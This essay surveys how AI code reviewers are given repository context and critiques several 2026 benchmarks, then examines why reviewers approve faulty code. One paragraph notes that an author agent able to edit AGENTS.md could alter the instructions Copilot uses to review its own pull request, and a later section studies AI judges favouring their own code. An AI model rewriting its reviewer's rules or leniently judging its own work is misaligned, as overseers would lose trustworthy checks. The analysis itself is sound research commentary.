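The reviewer therefore needs one line from a repository that may contain millions. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so either the model or another program has to choose what to include.

Keyword search is the simplest way. The tool splits the code into words, usually breaking a name such as time_left into "time" and "left", and scores each file against the words of a query. The usual scoring formula is BM25:

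score(d) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w,d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(w,d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

The sum runs over the words w in the query. f(w,d) is the number of times w occurs in file d, and IDF(w) is larger for words that occur in fewer files. |d| is the file's length, and L is the average file length. The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises a file's score, and b sets how strongly the formula penalises long files. *Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that selects context for coding agents, applies BM25 to four parts of each file: its path, the names it defines, its function signatures with their documentation, and all its identifiers.

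Keyword search takes little compute and needs no language model. A query for the exact name "time_left" finds worker.py immediately, but a query built from all the words in the diff may rank that file below others full of "session", "expires" and "milliseconds". Keyword search also misses callers that use another name for the function.

*Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related word-matching method to find similar code. The method divides the other files changed in the same commit into blocks of about 20 lines and gives the reviewer the five blocks most similar to the changed lines. In one pull request, a new function for deleting test resources used an old version of an API, while the matching function for creating them, in another changed file, used the newer version. When DeepSeek-V3 was shown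 the creation function, it suggested the newer version, as the human reviewer had. Without that function, the model recommended checking that the resource existed before deleting it. However, the method would miss worker.py because it searches only files that the commit changed.

Embedding search looks for code related in meaning to a query. A model turns each piece of code into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool also turns the query into an embedding and returns the pieces whose lists are closest to it. It can match "login expires" to code about session timeouts even if they share no words. The project has to build an index of embeddings and update it as the code changes.

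Searching for code with a similar meaning is a poor way to find a function's callers, though. As *TypeScript Repository Indexing for Code Agent Retrieval* (2026) explains, embeddings don't record which function calls which, or which types depend on one another. A search based on the changed function would probably rank other functions that calculate durations above the line that renews a session.

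The irrelevant results also take up space. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an agent has to write a function that checks whether a value can be stored as JSON. A search returns plenty of other JSON code but misses the places that will call the new function, so the agent may write a function that returns the wrong kind of result. Pan and colleagues studied writing code, but reviewers have a similar problem. The case studies in *AACR-Bench* identify irrelevant retrieved code as a significant cause of incorrect review comments.

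### Dependency graphs and code slicing

A dependency graph records the connections that similarity search misses. A program parses the repository, makes each function or other piece of code a node, and adds links for calls, imports and references. The review tool starts at the changed function and follows the links, so it can get from `time_left` to the worker in one step. ABCoder, the example in *TypeScript Repository Indexing for Code Agent Retrieval*, can return a function together with its callers, the functions it calls and the types it uses.

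The graph contains only the connections that the parser can work out. It may miss a call whose target the program chooses while running, and Sun and colleagues chose to study Go partly because such links are more ambiguous in Python. When space runs out, a tool must also decide which connections matter most. Rivet ranks direct dependencies above callers, and shortens code to a signature or summary before dropping it. That order suits an agent writing a function, because the agent needs to know what it can use. But for reviewing the change to time_left, the callers matter most, and shortening the worker's function to its signature would remove the comparison with 60.

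A tool can also query a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump from a name to its definition or list its uses. Sun and colleagues look up every name that appears in a changed line. They keep at most five passages showing uses of a name, each with up to three non-blank lines on either side of the use. Definitions added an average of 27 lines of context per change, and uses added 57.

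This method would probably miss the worker, even though a language server could find it easily. The changed lines contain the names session, expires_at and now. The name time_left is on the unchanged line above them, so the tool doesn't look up where the program uses it. Sun and colleagues also tested a more selective set of 13 rules, one of which looks up a function's uses when its signature changes. That rule wouldn't apply here because time_left still has the same name and takes the same input. A tool could find the worker by always looking up the uses of the function that contains the change.

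Code slicing selects individual lines. A backward slice contains the lines that influence a chosen line, and a forward slice contains the lines that it influences. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* applies the idea to C++ code at a large video service, where the functions involved in a change average 95 lines. Its system offers four levels of context:

1. The diff by itself.
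2. The smallest function that contains the change.
3. The lines that trace the variables to which the function assigns values.
4. Those lines, the lines that trace the values it reads, and the signatures of the functions it calls.

None of the four includes the function's callers, so none would include worker.py. A forward slice could reach it, but only if the tool follows code across files. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) computes slices only within the files that contain the bug, so a slice from time_left with that limit would not leave session.py. Slicing has the advantage of adding little text. In that study, slices were shorter on average than passages of ten lines on either side of the bug, while a language model sometimes selected more than 200,000 lines.

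### Instruction files in the repository

Search and parsing recover what the code contains. Teams write down other knowledge in instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. An agent usually looks for this file when a session starts and keeps its text in the prompt throughout (*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, 2026). Large projects can have more of these files in subdirectories. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the coding agents Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load these only when they read a file in the same part of the project. An agent that judges a change from the diff alone may therefore never receive the rules in those subdirectory files.

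Anthropic's review product reads two files, CLAUDE.md and REVIEW.md. CLAUDE.md holds the project's general instructions, and the product treats a new violation of them as a minor finding. It pastes REVIEW.md into the prompt of every reviewing agent as the highest-priority instructions. A team can use REVIEW.md to define what counts as a serious fault, exclude generated files or require a check on every pull request. Anthropic warns that a long file dilutes the rules that matter most. GitHub recommends keeping each instruction file for Copilot to at most about 1,000 lines, because Copilot may overlook rules in longer ones. Copilot doesn't follow links to outside websites, so a team that keeps its standards elsewhere has to copy them into the file.

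In the session example, a rule that durations are in seconds unless a function's name ends in "_ms" would turn an oddity into a clear violation, so the reviewer could object without having seen the worker. But the file can't include unwritten rules, and earlier research cited by Farrag found that many conventions develop within a codebase without anyone recording them.

Written rules can also be wrong or hard to interpret. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which 74% of instructions gave no reason. Without a reason, it is hard for a reviewer to recognise a justified exception. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* describes an instruction file for a Microsoft Azure project that mentioned an old directory that didn't exist. A human reviewer noticed the mistake, but OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly. A reviewer that trusts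 such a file will repeat the error when reviewing later changes.

Copilot reads its instructions from the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a convenient way for a team to test new instructions before merging them. However, it also lets an author agent with permission to edit AGENTS.md change the instructions Copilot uses to review the agent's own pull request.

These files seem to work better for setting rules than for describing a repository. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that they led author agents to run more tests and explore more, but did not give them an effective overview of the repository.

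### Agents that explore the repository

The methods described so far mostly select context before the review begins. An exploring agent chooses as it goes. It reads the diff, forms a question, opens a file or runs a search, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, describe such a system, built mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba. It assigns one agent to each changed file and gives it that file's diff, the relevant review rules and a list of the other changed files. The agent can then take up to 30 steps, using these tools:

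- Read up to 500 lines of a file.
- Find up to 100 files by name.
- Search the repository for a piece of text, with a limit of 100 matches and ten seconds.
- Read the diff of another changed file.
- Record a comment, or finish.

In the session example, the agent could find the problem in two steps, by searching for "time_left" and reading the lines around the match in worker.py. But it would have to think to look for callers, and a function with hundreds of uses would exceed the search limit. The instructions also forbid comments about other files, so the agent would have to present the problem as a fault in the change to time_left.

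The agent in OpenCodeReview can't run the program. Agents with access to a command line can, if the project and its dependencies are installed. They can run existing tests or write a new one for a suspected fault, but each step takes time and adds text for the model to read. Li and colleagues compared OpenCodeReview, their system, with Claude Code on 200 pull requests. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview averaged 83 seconds and 385,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while Claude Code averaged 13 minutes and 5.7 million tokens. With Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code's averages fell to under six minutes and 2.1 million tokens. OpenCodeReview's limits also led it to find fewer issues. With Opus 4.6, it found 301 of the 1,505 known issues, while Claude Code found 435. OpenCodeReview still scored higher overall because it made far fewer comments that matched no known issue.

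Commercial reviewers now explore projects too. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot searches the repository, reads linked issues and pull requests, and can reuse what it learned in earlier reviews. More context doesn't guarantee better reviews. In some experiments, including Atlassian's, the effect depends on which context the tool adds.

### Past discussions and other repositories

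Past reviews can explain why a project prefers one working solution to another. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 600 review threads about Linux memory management. About 60% of the threads involved a choice between plausible designs, and 34% raised a problem with a precedent in an earlier discussion. Three language models assigned these labels by majority vote. The 34% figure is probably too low, because the models compared each decision with only the eight most similar earlier ones.

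In one patch, the author had to clear a large block of memory. Two functions would work, but one was faster and the other paused regularly so that other programs could run. A reviewer recommended the second. Developers had discussed the same trade-off in April 2025 about a different set of patches, but a search for the new patch's wording could easily miss that discussion.

Zhou and colleagues' system, DesignLore, therefore organises past decisions by the code pattern that prompted them. A language model first extracts suggestions from the emails and groups those that address the same question. It then summarises each group as a problem, the options and their pros and cons, the decision, and the reason for it. For a new patch, the system looks up decisions prompted by similar code. This method takes a lot of preparation, and the reviewer must still check that the conditions behind an old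 decision hold in the current code.

Code in other repositories is harder for a reviewer to find. If a separate mobile app read the result of time_left through the web service, searching the service's repository would not reveal the app. A reviewer may not even read linked repositories. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site says there is no documented guarantee that Copilot reviews read submodules, which are other repositories included within a project. That answer is a weak source, so a team that depends on such code should test its reviewer with a known fault.

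### Intent

A reviewer who can read every file can check that a change fits the existing code, but not that it does what the person requesting it wanted. Suppose a shop's owner asks for a discount on orders of 100 dollars or more, but the program's code, description and tests are all written for orders over 100 dollars. The program is wrong, and a reviewer can only discover this by seeing the request. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) treats checking code against its requirement as a separate task, which it calls requirement-conformance judgement.

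A reviewer that has the original request can check for parts the author left out and changes nobody asked for. The pull request's description is a poor substitute when an agent wrote it, because any misreading in the code and tests will probably be in the description too. Some review setups withhold the author agent's reasoning from the reviewer for a related reason. The original issue can also be incomplete. If it omits the exact limit for the discount, the reviewer can point out the ambiguity but can't resolve it.

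Reviewers also raise false alarms when they don't know the intent behind code. Suppose a team stopped a payment function from retrying failed payments because the retries sometimes charged customers twice. A reviewer who doesn't know this might reasonably recommend adding retries. In the code, a deliberate omission looks the same as a forgotten feature, and developers reject some AI comments for this reason. According to research cited by Kamalı and colleagues, human reviewers often don't know the reasons for a change either, and understanding its context is their main challenge.

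A project can reduce the problem by recording its decisions and giving the records to the reviewer. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a reviewer agent compared specifications with earlier design decisions before another agent wrote the code. The reviewer reported eight cases in which a specification failed to cover a recorded decision. The study had no independent list of real defects, so it's unknown how many of these reports were correct. For a small decision such as the single payment attempt, a comment beside the code may be enough, since any reviewer that opens the file will see the reason.

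## Whether more context finds more defects

In the session example, one line from worker.py proves that an unremarkable diff contains a bug. A real reviewer doesn't know in advance which line it needs, and much of what its search method selects may be irrelevant to the bug. Experiments on whether the extra text helps have had conflicting results. Retrieved code made almost no difference in one, was associated with worse reviews in another, and helped a little in a third. Much of the conflict comes from the design of the experiments, and some comes from a mislabeled table. *CR-Bench-v2* can't show whether extra context helps, because its models saw only the diff and its selection process may have removed the bugs that need outside context to find.

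### Comments sorted by the context they need

*AACR-Bench* contains 200 pull requests from 50 popular repositories in ten programming languages, with an answer key of 1,505 review comments. Engineers labelled each comment with the context a reviewer needs to make it. The diff is enough for 754 comments, or half of them. Another 518 need the rest of the changed file, and 233 need something from the wider repository, such as another file or the pull request's description. The half that need only the diff is close to the 46% of bugs that Yang and colleagues found visible in the diff of public projects.

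Human reviewers supplied only 391 of the comments. For the other 1,114, the team ran six language models on the same pull requests through two review tools, removed duplicates, and had at least two engineers from a group of 80 check each finding. This makes the answer key much fuller than one built from human comments, but the five models that the benchmark tests are among those six. Each of 1,027 comments was found by only one model, so each tested model is partly marked against its own earlier findings. This probably inflates recall, but it matters less when comparing the same model with and without extra context.

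Each model reviewed the pull requests in four ways. In the first, it saw one hunk (a continuous block of changes in a diff) at a time, with the pull request's title and description. In the second and third, it also received the three passages of code that BM25 or an embedding search ranked highest. In the fourth, it ran as an agent in Claude Code and explored the repository. A comment counted as correct if it covered some of the same lines as a comment in the key and a language model judged that both raised the same concern. The table gives the recall of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

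| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Needs the diff (754) | Needs the file (518) | Needs the repository (233) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved code | 45.8% | 40.5% | 38.6% |
| BM25 | 46.7% | 41.3% | 38.6% |
| Embedding search | 46.8% | 38.0% | 40.8% |
| Agent | 12.0% | 16.8% | 13.8% |

Retrieval barely helps in the last column, where it should help most. Claude's recall there did not change with BM25, and with embedding search Claude found five more of the 233 comments. Of the other four models, only Qwen3-Coder improved on these comments with either search method. The other three got slightly worse with both.

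One of the benchmark's case studies suggests a reason. Claude was reviewing a change to the Russian translation file of Cherry Studio, a chat application. BM25 retrieved a function that handles the arrow keys in a menu as context. Claude correctly pointed out that the name "defaultaides" didn't follow the file's naming pattern, which it could see from the diff alone.

A model with no retrieved code still finds 39% of the comments that need the repository, partly because titles and descriptions count as repository context, and every reviewer had those. Volume also helps. Claude's recall and precision imply that it made about 7,400 comments without retrieved code, or 37 per pull request, and some of those will be lucky guesses. A reviewer that has never seen worker.py could still warn that callers of time_left may expect seconds, and the benchmark would give it the same credit as one that had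 found the faulty line.

### A table with the wrong labels

*AACR-Bench* reports that BM25 retrieval lowered the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of Claude's reviews from 14.46 to 9.98, a loss of 31%. DeepSeek-V3.2 seemed to benefit, with its F1 rising from 9.71 to 15.59. The paper concludes that the best retrieval method depends on the model.

The published numbers contradict this. Since the three groups of comments make up the whole key, a model's overall recall must equal the average of its three recalls, weighted by the size of each group:

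R = (754 · R_diff + 518 · R_file + 233 · R_repo) / 1,505

The BM25 rows of the main results table seem to have the wrong model names. Claude's unrounded recalls with BM25 are 46.68%, 41.31% and 38.63%, which combine to 43.59%, but the table lists 35.75% for Claude and 43.59% for GPT-5.2. The same calculation for each of the other four models also gives a recall that the table lists under another model's name. With no retrieved code and with embedding search, all ten results match the right model to within 0.01 points. The next table lists each BM25 row under the model whose recall it matches.

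| Model | F1, no retrieved code | F1 with BM25, as published | F1 with BM25, reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.46 | 9.98 | 14.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.71 | 15.59 | 9.98 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.03 | 14.69 | 15.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.19 | 14.64 | 11.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 14.00 | 11.69 | 14.69 |

After the correction, BM25 changes no model's F1 by more than 0.7 points. The labels could be wrong in the breakdown instead, but the comment counts suggest that the error is in the main table. As published, DeepSeek goes from 2.29 comments per hunk to 0.89 when BM25 adds three passages, while Qwen3-Coder goes from 1.02 to 2.39. With the labels reassigned, every model writes about as many comments with BM25 as without it.

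This reassignment is based on arithmetic from the published tables, and only the raw outputs could confirm it. The version of the paper dated 2 February 2026 still has the original labels, both in the main text and in the appendix. Until a correction appears, *AACR-Bench* is not reliable evidence that keyword retrieval harms Claude or helps DeepSeek. The reassigned results suggest that giving either model three passages chosen for their similarity to the diff makes hardly any difference.

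### Claude as an agent

The largest contrast in the benchmark is between Claude with no retrieved code and Claude as an agent. The agent had lower recall (10.10%, down from 42.86%) but higher precision (39.90%, up from 8.70%), and it wrote about two comments per pull request instead of 37. The team's interpretation is that agents focus too much on distant parts of the repository and miss obvious faults in the diff.

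But the two reviewers also had different instructions. The prompt for the single-hunk reviewer asked for defects, security weaknesses, and problems with performance, maintainability and readability. The agent had the strict prompt, which excludes anything uncertain and general concerns about code quality. Of the 1,505 comments in the key, 626 concern maintainability or readability, so the agent was told to leave out much of what the benchmark gives credit for.

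That ban can't account for the whole gap. The agent matched about 152 comments, so it found at most 17% of the 879 that weren't about maintainability. The demand for certainty probably explains part of the remainder, and the division of work may too. The single-hunk reviewer examined each of about 4,300 hunks separately, while the agent received a whole pull request at once. The experiment changed the instructions, the division of work and repository access all at once, so it can't show the effect of access alone.

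Claude's three recall figures as an agent average 13.9% when weighted by group size, but the main table gives 10.10%, and no other row has 13.9%. The three percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of comments. For instance, 16.84% of 518 is 87.2. The team may have calculated them on a different set of comments. This weakens its claim that agents, unlike the other reviewers, do better as the required context grows. Recall rises at each step from diff to file to repository for only two of the five models, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Coder. Claude peaks at the file level, and GLM-4.7 declines.

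Low recall isn't inherent to agents. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 reached 29% recall in Li and colleagues' comparison, which appears to use the same pull requests and answer key.

The benchmark's results by programming language are confounded in the same way. GPT-5.2's F1 on C# fell from 0.309 with no retrieved code to 0.095 when it ran as an agent, while Claude's on Java rose from 0.142 to 0.241. The team takes this as a sign that the value of context depends on the language. But with about 20 pull requests per language and two different sets of instructions, the differences could just as well come from the kinds of comments in each language's answer key.

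### More context and lower scores

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) goes further and concludes that context made all eight tested models worse at review and that teams should give reviewers only the diff. The benchmark has 350 pull requests, with human review comments as the answer key, and the experiment used 100 of these pull requests. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each answered a single prompt and could not explore the repository.

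In the first of three settings, the prompt contained the diff, some metadata and a short model-written summary of the change. The second added related code and, for some projects, an explanation of how configuration values reach the code that uses them. The third added test outlines. According to the summary of results, the models found 15% to 31% of the human-flagged issues in the first setting, but the lowest figure in the results table is 21%.

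Kumar reports detection rates for the first setting only. The evidence of decline is a composite score:

s = 0.40r + 0.25p + 0.15a + 0.10q + 0.05e − 0.25h − 0.15ρ − 0.10φ

Here r is recall and p is precision. The next three terms reward comments that are close in meaning to the human ones (a), easy to act on (q), and confirmed by the key (e). The last three penalise fabricated claims (h), repetition (ρ) and too many plausible comments that match nothing in the key (φ). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.190, 0.135 and 0.122 in the three settings. A reviewer's score could fall that much without the reviewer missing any more defects. For example, if the share of fabricated comments rose by 22 percentage points, that term alone would lower the score by 0.055, which is Sonnet's entire loss between the first setting and the second. So reviews scored lower with added context, but the results don't show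 whether they found fewer defects.

All eight models scored lower in the third setting than in the first. But both Mistral models improved between the second setting and the third, so the decline was less regular than the paper's term "monotonic" implies.

Kumar attributes the decline to diluted attention, citing research on how models lose track of information in long prompts. But the three settings contain about 2,000, 2,200 and 2,500 tokens, all short for a current model. Kumar acknowledges that length alone can't be the cause and proposes that models fail to tell changed lines from unchanged ones when both appear in one stream of text. This is possible, and marking the changed lines clearly would test it, but Kumar leaves that experiment to future work.

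A simpler explanation is that the added material pushed out part of the diff. The average pull request in the benchmark adds 218 lines and removes 63. At roughly ten tokens per line, the diff would need about 2,800 tokens, more than any of the settings allows. The program that builds the prompts drops whole files when space runs out, and its target is 40% of the space for the diff, 30% for related code, 20% for tests and 10% for metadata. In a 2,500-token prompt, that leaves about 1,000 tokens for the diff. The first setting includes no related code or tests, so it could show considerably more of the diff. If this happened often, the experiment compared reviewers that were given different amounts of the diff.

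The steepest drop was on pull requests whose issues depend on unchanged code in the same file, which is where extra context ought to help. Sonnet's score on these fell from 0.22 to 0.10 in the second setting, and DeepSeek V3's from 0.20 to 0.10. However, the categories are doubtful. Kumar first gives the shares as 34% for issues visible in the diff, 40% for those that depend on the same file and 26% for those that depend on other files, but later as 66%, 21% and 12%. The second set is probably right, because its counts add up to 350. The sorting also relies on whether the human reviewer's comment was attached to a line inside the diff. A comment on the time_left change would normally be attached to the changed line, so the benchmark would class the fault as visible in the diff even though the evidence is in worker.py.

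These results are much too narrow to support the advice to use only the diff. They cover one way of packing a very small prompt, and don't show how a reviewer would perform if it could open the files it wanted.

### Chosen and random code in the Go study

Sun and colleagues added much more text and got better results. They had DeepSeek-V3 list every problem it could see in 1,438 hunks of Go code, each at most 20 lines long. To score a list, they passed each comment to a version of CodeReviewer trained to revise code. The list succeeded if at least one comment led to exactly the revision the human author had made. Human reviewers' comments succeed on 36.1% of the hunks by this test, so that is roughly the ceiling.

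| Context added to the hunk | Lines added | Comments per hunk | Hunks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.8% |
| Random code from the same commit | 149 | 3.9 | 23.0% |
| The enclosing function | 67 | 3.7 | 23.6% |
| Definitions and uses of names | 81 | 3.7 | 23.7% |
| Similar code from the same commit | 83 | 3.9 | 24.0% |
| Enclosing function and similar code | 149 | 4.1 | 25.6% |
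| All three kinds | 216 | 4.3 | 24.9% |

In the row for random code, passages picked at random from other files in the commit produced about a third of the best combination's gain. Some of them may have been relevant by chance, since people tend to change related files together. But extra text of any kind also made the model write more comments, which gave it more chances of a success, and the scoring doesn't penalize false alarms.

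The best combination and random code added the same number of lines and produced almost the same number of comments, so comparing them removes most of this advantage. The remaining difference of 2.5 percentage points, or about 37 of the 1,438 hunks, is a fair estimate of the small gain from careful selection.

The published examples suggest that more context helps when it contains something to compare the change with. In OpenTelemetry, a monitoring library, a change checked that a link was valid before calling the function that adds it. Given that function's definition, the model suggested moving the check inside the function, as the human reviewer had. In Kiali, a tool for managing network services, code for encrypted traffic passed the label "http" instead of "tls". The model flagged the error when given similar code in which the label matched the function name. The outdated API version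 in the code that deletes test resources also became visible through such a comparison.

When Sun and colleagues added definitions and uses to the Kiali prompt as well, the model stopped reporting the wrong label. Across the whole test, all three kinds of context together did about ten hunks worse than the best pair. They infer that useful evidence gets lost among competing material. That's a reasonable reading of the example, but the overall difference is small and depends on the prompt. With shorter instructions that omitted the list of defect types, all three kinds together did best, by about four hunks. With those instructions, definitions and uses alone, or similar code alone, did no better than the bare hunk.

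The team got its best result by running the review twice, with and without context, and combining the lists. This raised successes to 28.0%, with an average of 7.2 comments per hunk. The review without context found problems that the one with context had missed, although any second attempt would probably have added some. A filter then removed comments that led to no revision or repeated an earlier one. Keeping at most five of the rest cut the average to 3.1 comments with almost no loss of successes. However, the filter and the scoring both use CodeReviewer, so the filter could hardly discard a comment that the scoring would have counted. The result doesn't show whether the filter also keeps the comments that people find useful.

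### Past reviews at Atlassian

The experiments so far added code or a description of it. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes a test of adding context from past pull requests in Rovo Dev, the company's code review product. The system looks for past issues in the same repository that are similar to the pull request's issue in Jira, Atlassian's tool for tracking work. It then gives the reviewer the diff of a pull request that resolved one of those past issues, its review discussion, or both.

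Suitable precedents are rare. Of 3,492 cases in Atlassian's internal benchmark, 2,620 had a valid Jira issue, and only 220 also had a similar past issue that could supply a diff, review comments or both. On those 220, precision rose from 5.9% to 8.3% (p = 0.17) and recall from 7.3% to 9.8% (p = 0.21). Neither change was statistically significant. Atlassian emphasises a stricter measure, which it calls "Precision Perfect" and doesn't define, because it rose from 1.4% to 4.5% (p = 0.03). But the company tested four measures under three conditions, so one p-value below 0.05 among the twelve would be unsurprising even if the context had no effect.

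Atlassian also tried precedents from other repositories but decided against them, saying the quality gains "evaporated". The figures are less clear. The gains in recall and the two stricter measures shrank, but precision rose from 5.6% to 8.0%, almost exactly as much as before and with a slightly lower p-value of 0.13. Individual cases support the decision better, because the borrowed diffs referred to files, classes and frameworks that the project under review didn't have.

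The company then ran the system on live pull requests. In an internal trial, only 34 runs received the extra context. Authors changed their code in response to 59.3% of the comments in those runs, compared with 45.9% without the context. A larger experiment with outside customers followed in March 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Runs in the customer experiment | Number of runs | Comments per run | Comments that led to a code change |
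|---|---|---|---|
| Without past reviews | 7,777 | 2.28 | 31.9% |
| With a past diff and its review comments | 875 | 2.11 | 41.9% |

The share was 36.9% with the past diff alone. The reviewer with both kinds of context posted slightly fewer comments, but authors acted on more of them, about 0.88 per run instead of 0.73.

The difference of ten percentage points is smaller than the one in the internal trial, but it is based on far more runs. The context may not explain all of it. The 7,777 control runs are almost exactly half of the experiment's 15,616, which suggests that Atlassian split all runs evenly and then divided the test half by which precedents the search found. If so, the 875 runs all had a similar past issue, while most of the control runs probably had none. Pull requests that resemble earlier work may be more routine, and their authors may act on comments more often regardless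 of what the reviewer has read. A fair comparison would run the same search for the control group, withhold the results, and count only the pull requests where the search found something. Atlassian doesn't say whether it did this.

Two case studies show how the reviewer used precedents. In sensor firmware, it asked for a function's signature to match the exact form used in a recent change to a neighbouring module. It also flagged inconsistent spacing. In an automated testing project, the reviewer drew on an earlier discussion to point out that the code stored web responses without validating them, and it identified an unused class that a previous reviewer had called dead code. Authors acted on all of these comments. Most of the comments concern a team's conventions, which a reviewer can't easily infer from the code, and only a few concern faults that would make the program fail.

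### Which context helped

Context helped most clearly when it gave the reviewer code to compare with the change. In the Go study, a model answering one detailed prompt was given the enclosing function and similar code from the same commit. This helped with inconsistencies, such as an old API version or a label that contradicts the function beside it. Past diffs and reviews probably help in the same way with a team's conventions, though the size of Atlassian's effect is uncertain. In *AACR-Bench*, adding the three most similar passages from anywhere in the repository made almost no difference, even for the comments that needed the repository. The choice of context seems to matter more than the amount, since the Go study got good results with about 150 added lines and *SWE-PRBench* got bad results with perhaps 50.

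There is still no good measurement of whether repository access helps a reviewer find bugs like the one in worker.py. Measuring this would require running an agent once with access to the repository and once without, on bugs whose evidence is in another file, with the same instructions and comment limit each time. *AACR-Bench* has suitable comments but changed the instructions along with the access. ContextCRBench, a 2025 benchmark covering nine languages and 90 repositories, can't be used for this because, according to *AACR-Bench*, its context stops at the changed file. LAURA, a 2025 system that retrieves context for the reviewer, improved generated reviews by up to 38% on one measure of quality. Kumar cites that figure as evidence that curated context helps, and calls the second setting of *SWE-PRBench* an "uncurated baseline". This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *SWE-PRBench*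 to have ruled out poor selection as the cause of the decline.

All these experiments used models from before mid-2026, and newer ones may make better use of a repository. Access to the repository isn't enough by itself, though. Yang and colleagues' reviewers could open any file, and they still caught bugs visible in the diff much more often than bugs that weren't.

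## Why a reviewer approves faulty code

Even with access to the whole repository, the best agent Yang and colleagues tested omitted 28% of the known bugs from its top five findings. A reviewer may approve faulty code because it lacks knowledge it needs, but also because it favours code like its own, shares a mistaken assumption with the author agent, or is swayed by the text around the code.

In an invented example, an online shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. An author agent writes code that counts the 30 days from purchase, and a reviewer agent approves it. The table shows how each cause could lead to that approval.

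| Cause | What happens | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The delivery rule is in a policy file that the reviewer never sees | Giving the reviewer the file |
| Self-preference | The code looks like the reviewer's own, so the reviewer judges it leniently | A reviewer built on another model |
| Shared assumption | The request says only "30 days", and both agents assume that they run from the purchase | A clearer request, or a reviewer that reads it differently |
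| Surrounding text | The description claims that the code follows the returns policy, and the reviewer doesn't check | Checking the claim separately |

The approval looks the same in all four cases, so to tell the causes apart, researchers have to keep the code fixed and change one other thing, such as the reviewer's model or the stated author.

### Missing knowledge and overlooked bugs

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models write functions for 184 Java and 190 Python problems. The same models then judged one another's functions and human-written solutions. For each judgment, the model saw the task description and the function, but no other code from the project. The team used tests to decide which functions were correct.

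The best judge was GPT-4-turbo, which is now long out of date. In Java, it approved 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.6. In Python, it approved 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.3. With the same prompt, it leaned towards approving Java code and rejecting Python code.

To find out why the models approved wrong code, the team read 15 false approvals from each model. In 37% of the cases, the model had overlooked a bug, such as a missing check that the description asked for. In 32%, it lacked information about other code that a correct solution needed, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. Missing or unclear information therefore accounts for more than half of the sample. But the models judged no better on the problems that depend on no outside code. Supplying the missing code would probably have prevented some false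 approvals, but it would not have made these models reliable.

Crupi and colleagues also found that the same judges were much better at catching artificial bugs. They took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both approved. For each, a tool made a buggy copy, and the team wrote another copy that looked different but behaved identically. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the equivalent Java copies and 36% of the Python ones, but its d′ was about 2 or higher, far above its 0.6 and 0.3 on the original functions. Choosing functions that the models had already approved made the task easier. Even so, a random edit probably stands out in a sound function, while an author agent that misunderstands a task writes code consistent with the misunderstanding. Tests with planted bugs may therefore overstate how many of an agent's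 real mistakes a reviewer would catch.

### Preference for one's own code

Self-preference is a model's tendency to judge its own output, or output like it, more favourably than it deserves. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models such as GPT-4 preferred their own summaries to those written by other models and people. Tests can check a model's verdict on code, but not its preference between two summaries.

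Crupi and colleagues measure this with a bias coefficient:

b = (Σ Jᵢ − Σ Oᵢ) / N

N is the number of functions by one author that the judge examines. Jᵢ is 1 if the judge approves function i and 0 otherwise, and Oᵢ is 1 if the function passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The coefficient equals the number of false approvals minus the number of false rejections, divided by N, so it is positive when the judge approves more functions than pass and negative when it approves fewer.

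A judge can make many errors and still have a coefficient near zero, because missed faults and false alarms cancel out. In the earlier example with 200 changes, the reviewer that approves everything has a coefficient of +0.15. The reviewer that misses 20 of the 30 faults and raises 34 false alarms has a coefficient of −0.07, so it appears slightly too strict even though it approves two-thirds of the faulty changes.

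The table gives the Java results for the five most reliable judges. The third column is an unweighted average of the published coefficients for the other seven models' code.

| Judge | Its own code | Other models' code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
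| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.27 |

Only GPT-4-turbo favoured its own code by a statistically significant margin, and the team classes the effect size as negligible. The DeepSeek and CodeLlama judges overrated their own code less than any other model's.

Crupi and colleagues also conclude that the models underestimate human-written code, perhaps because it seems less natural to them. The coefficient is a poor basis for this. The team had removed every problem whose human solution failed the tests, so all the remaining human solutions were correct. A judge can't falsely approve a correct function, so its coefficient for human code can only be zero or negative. GPT-4-turbo's −0.47 means that it rejected 47% of the human solutions.

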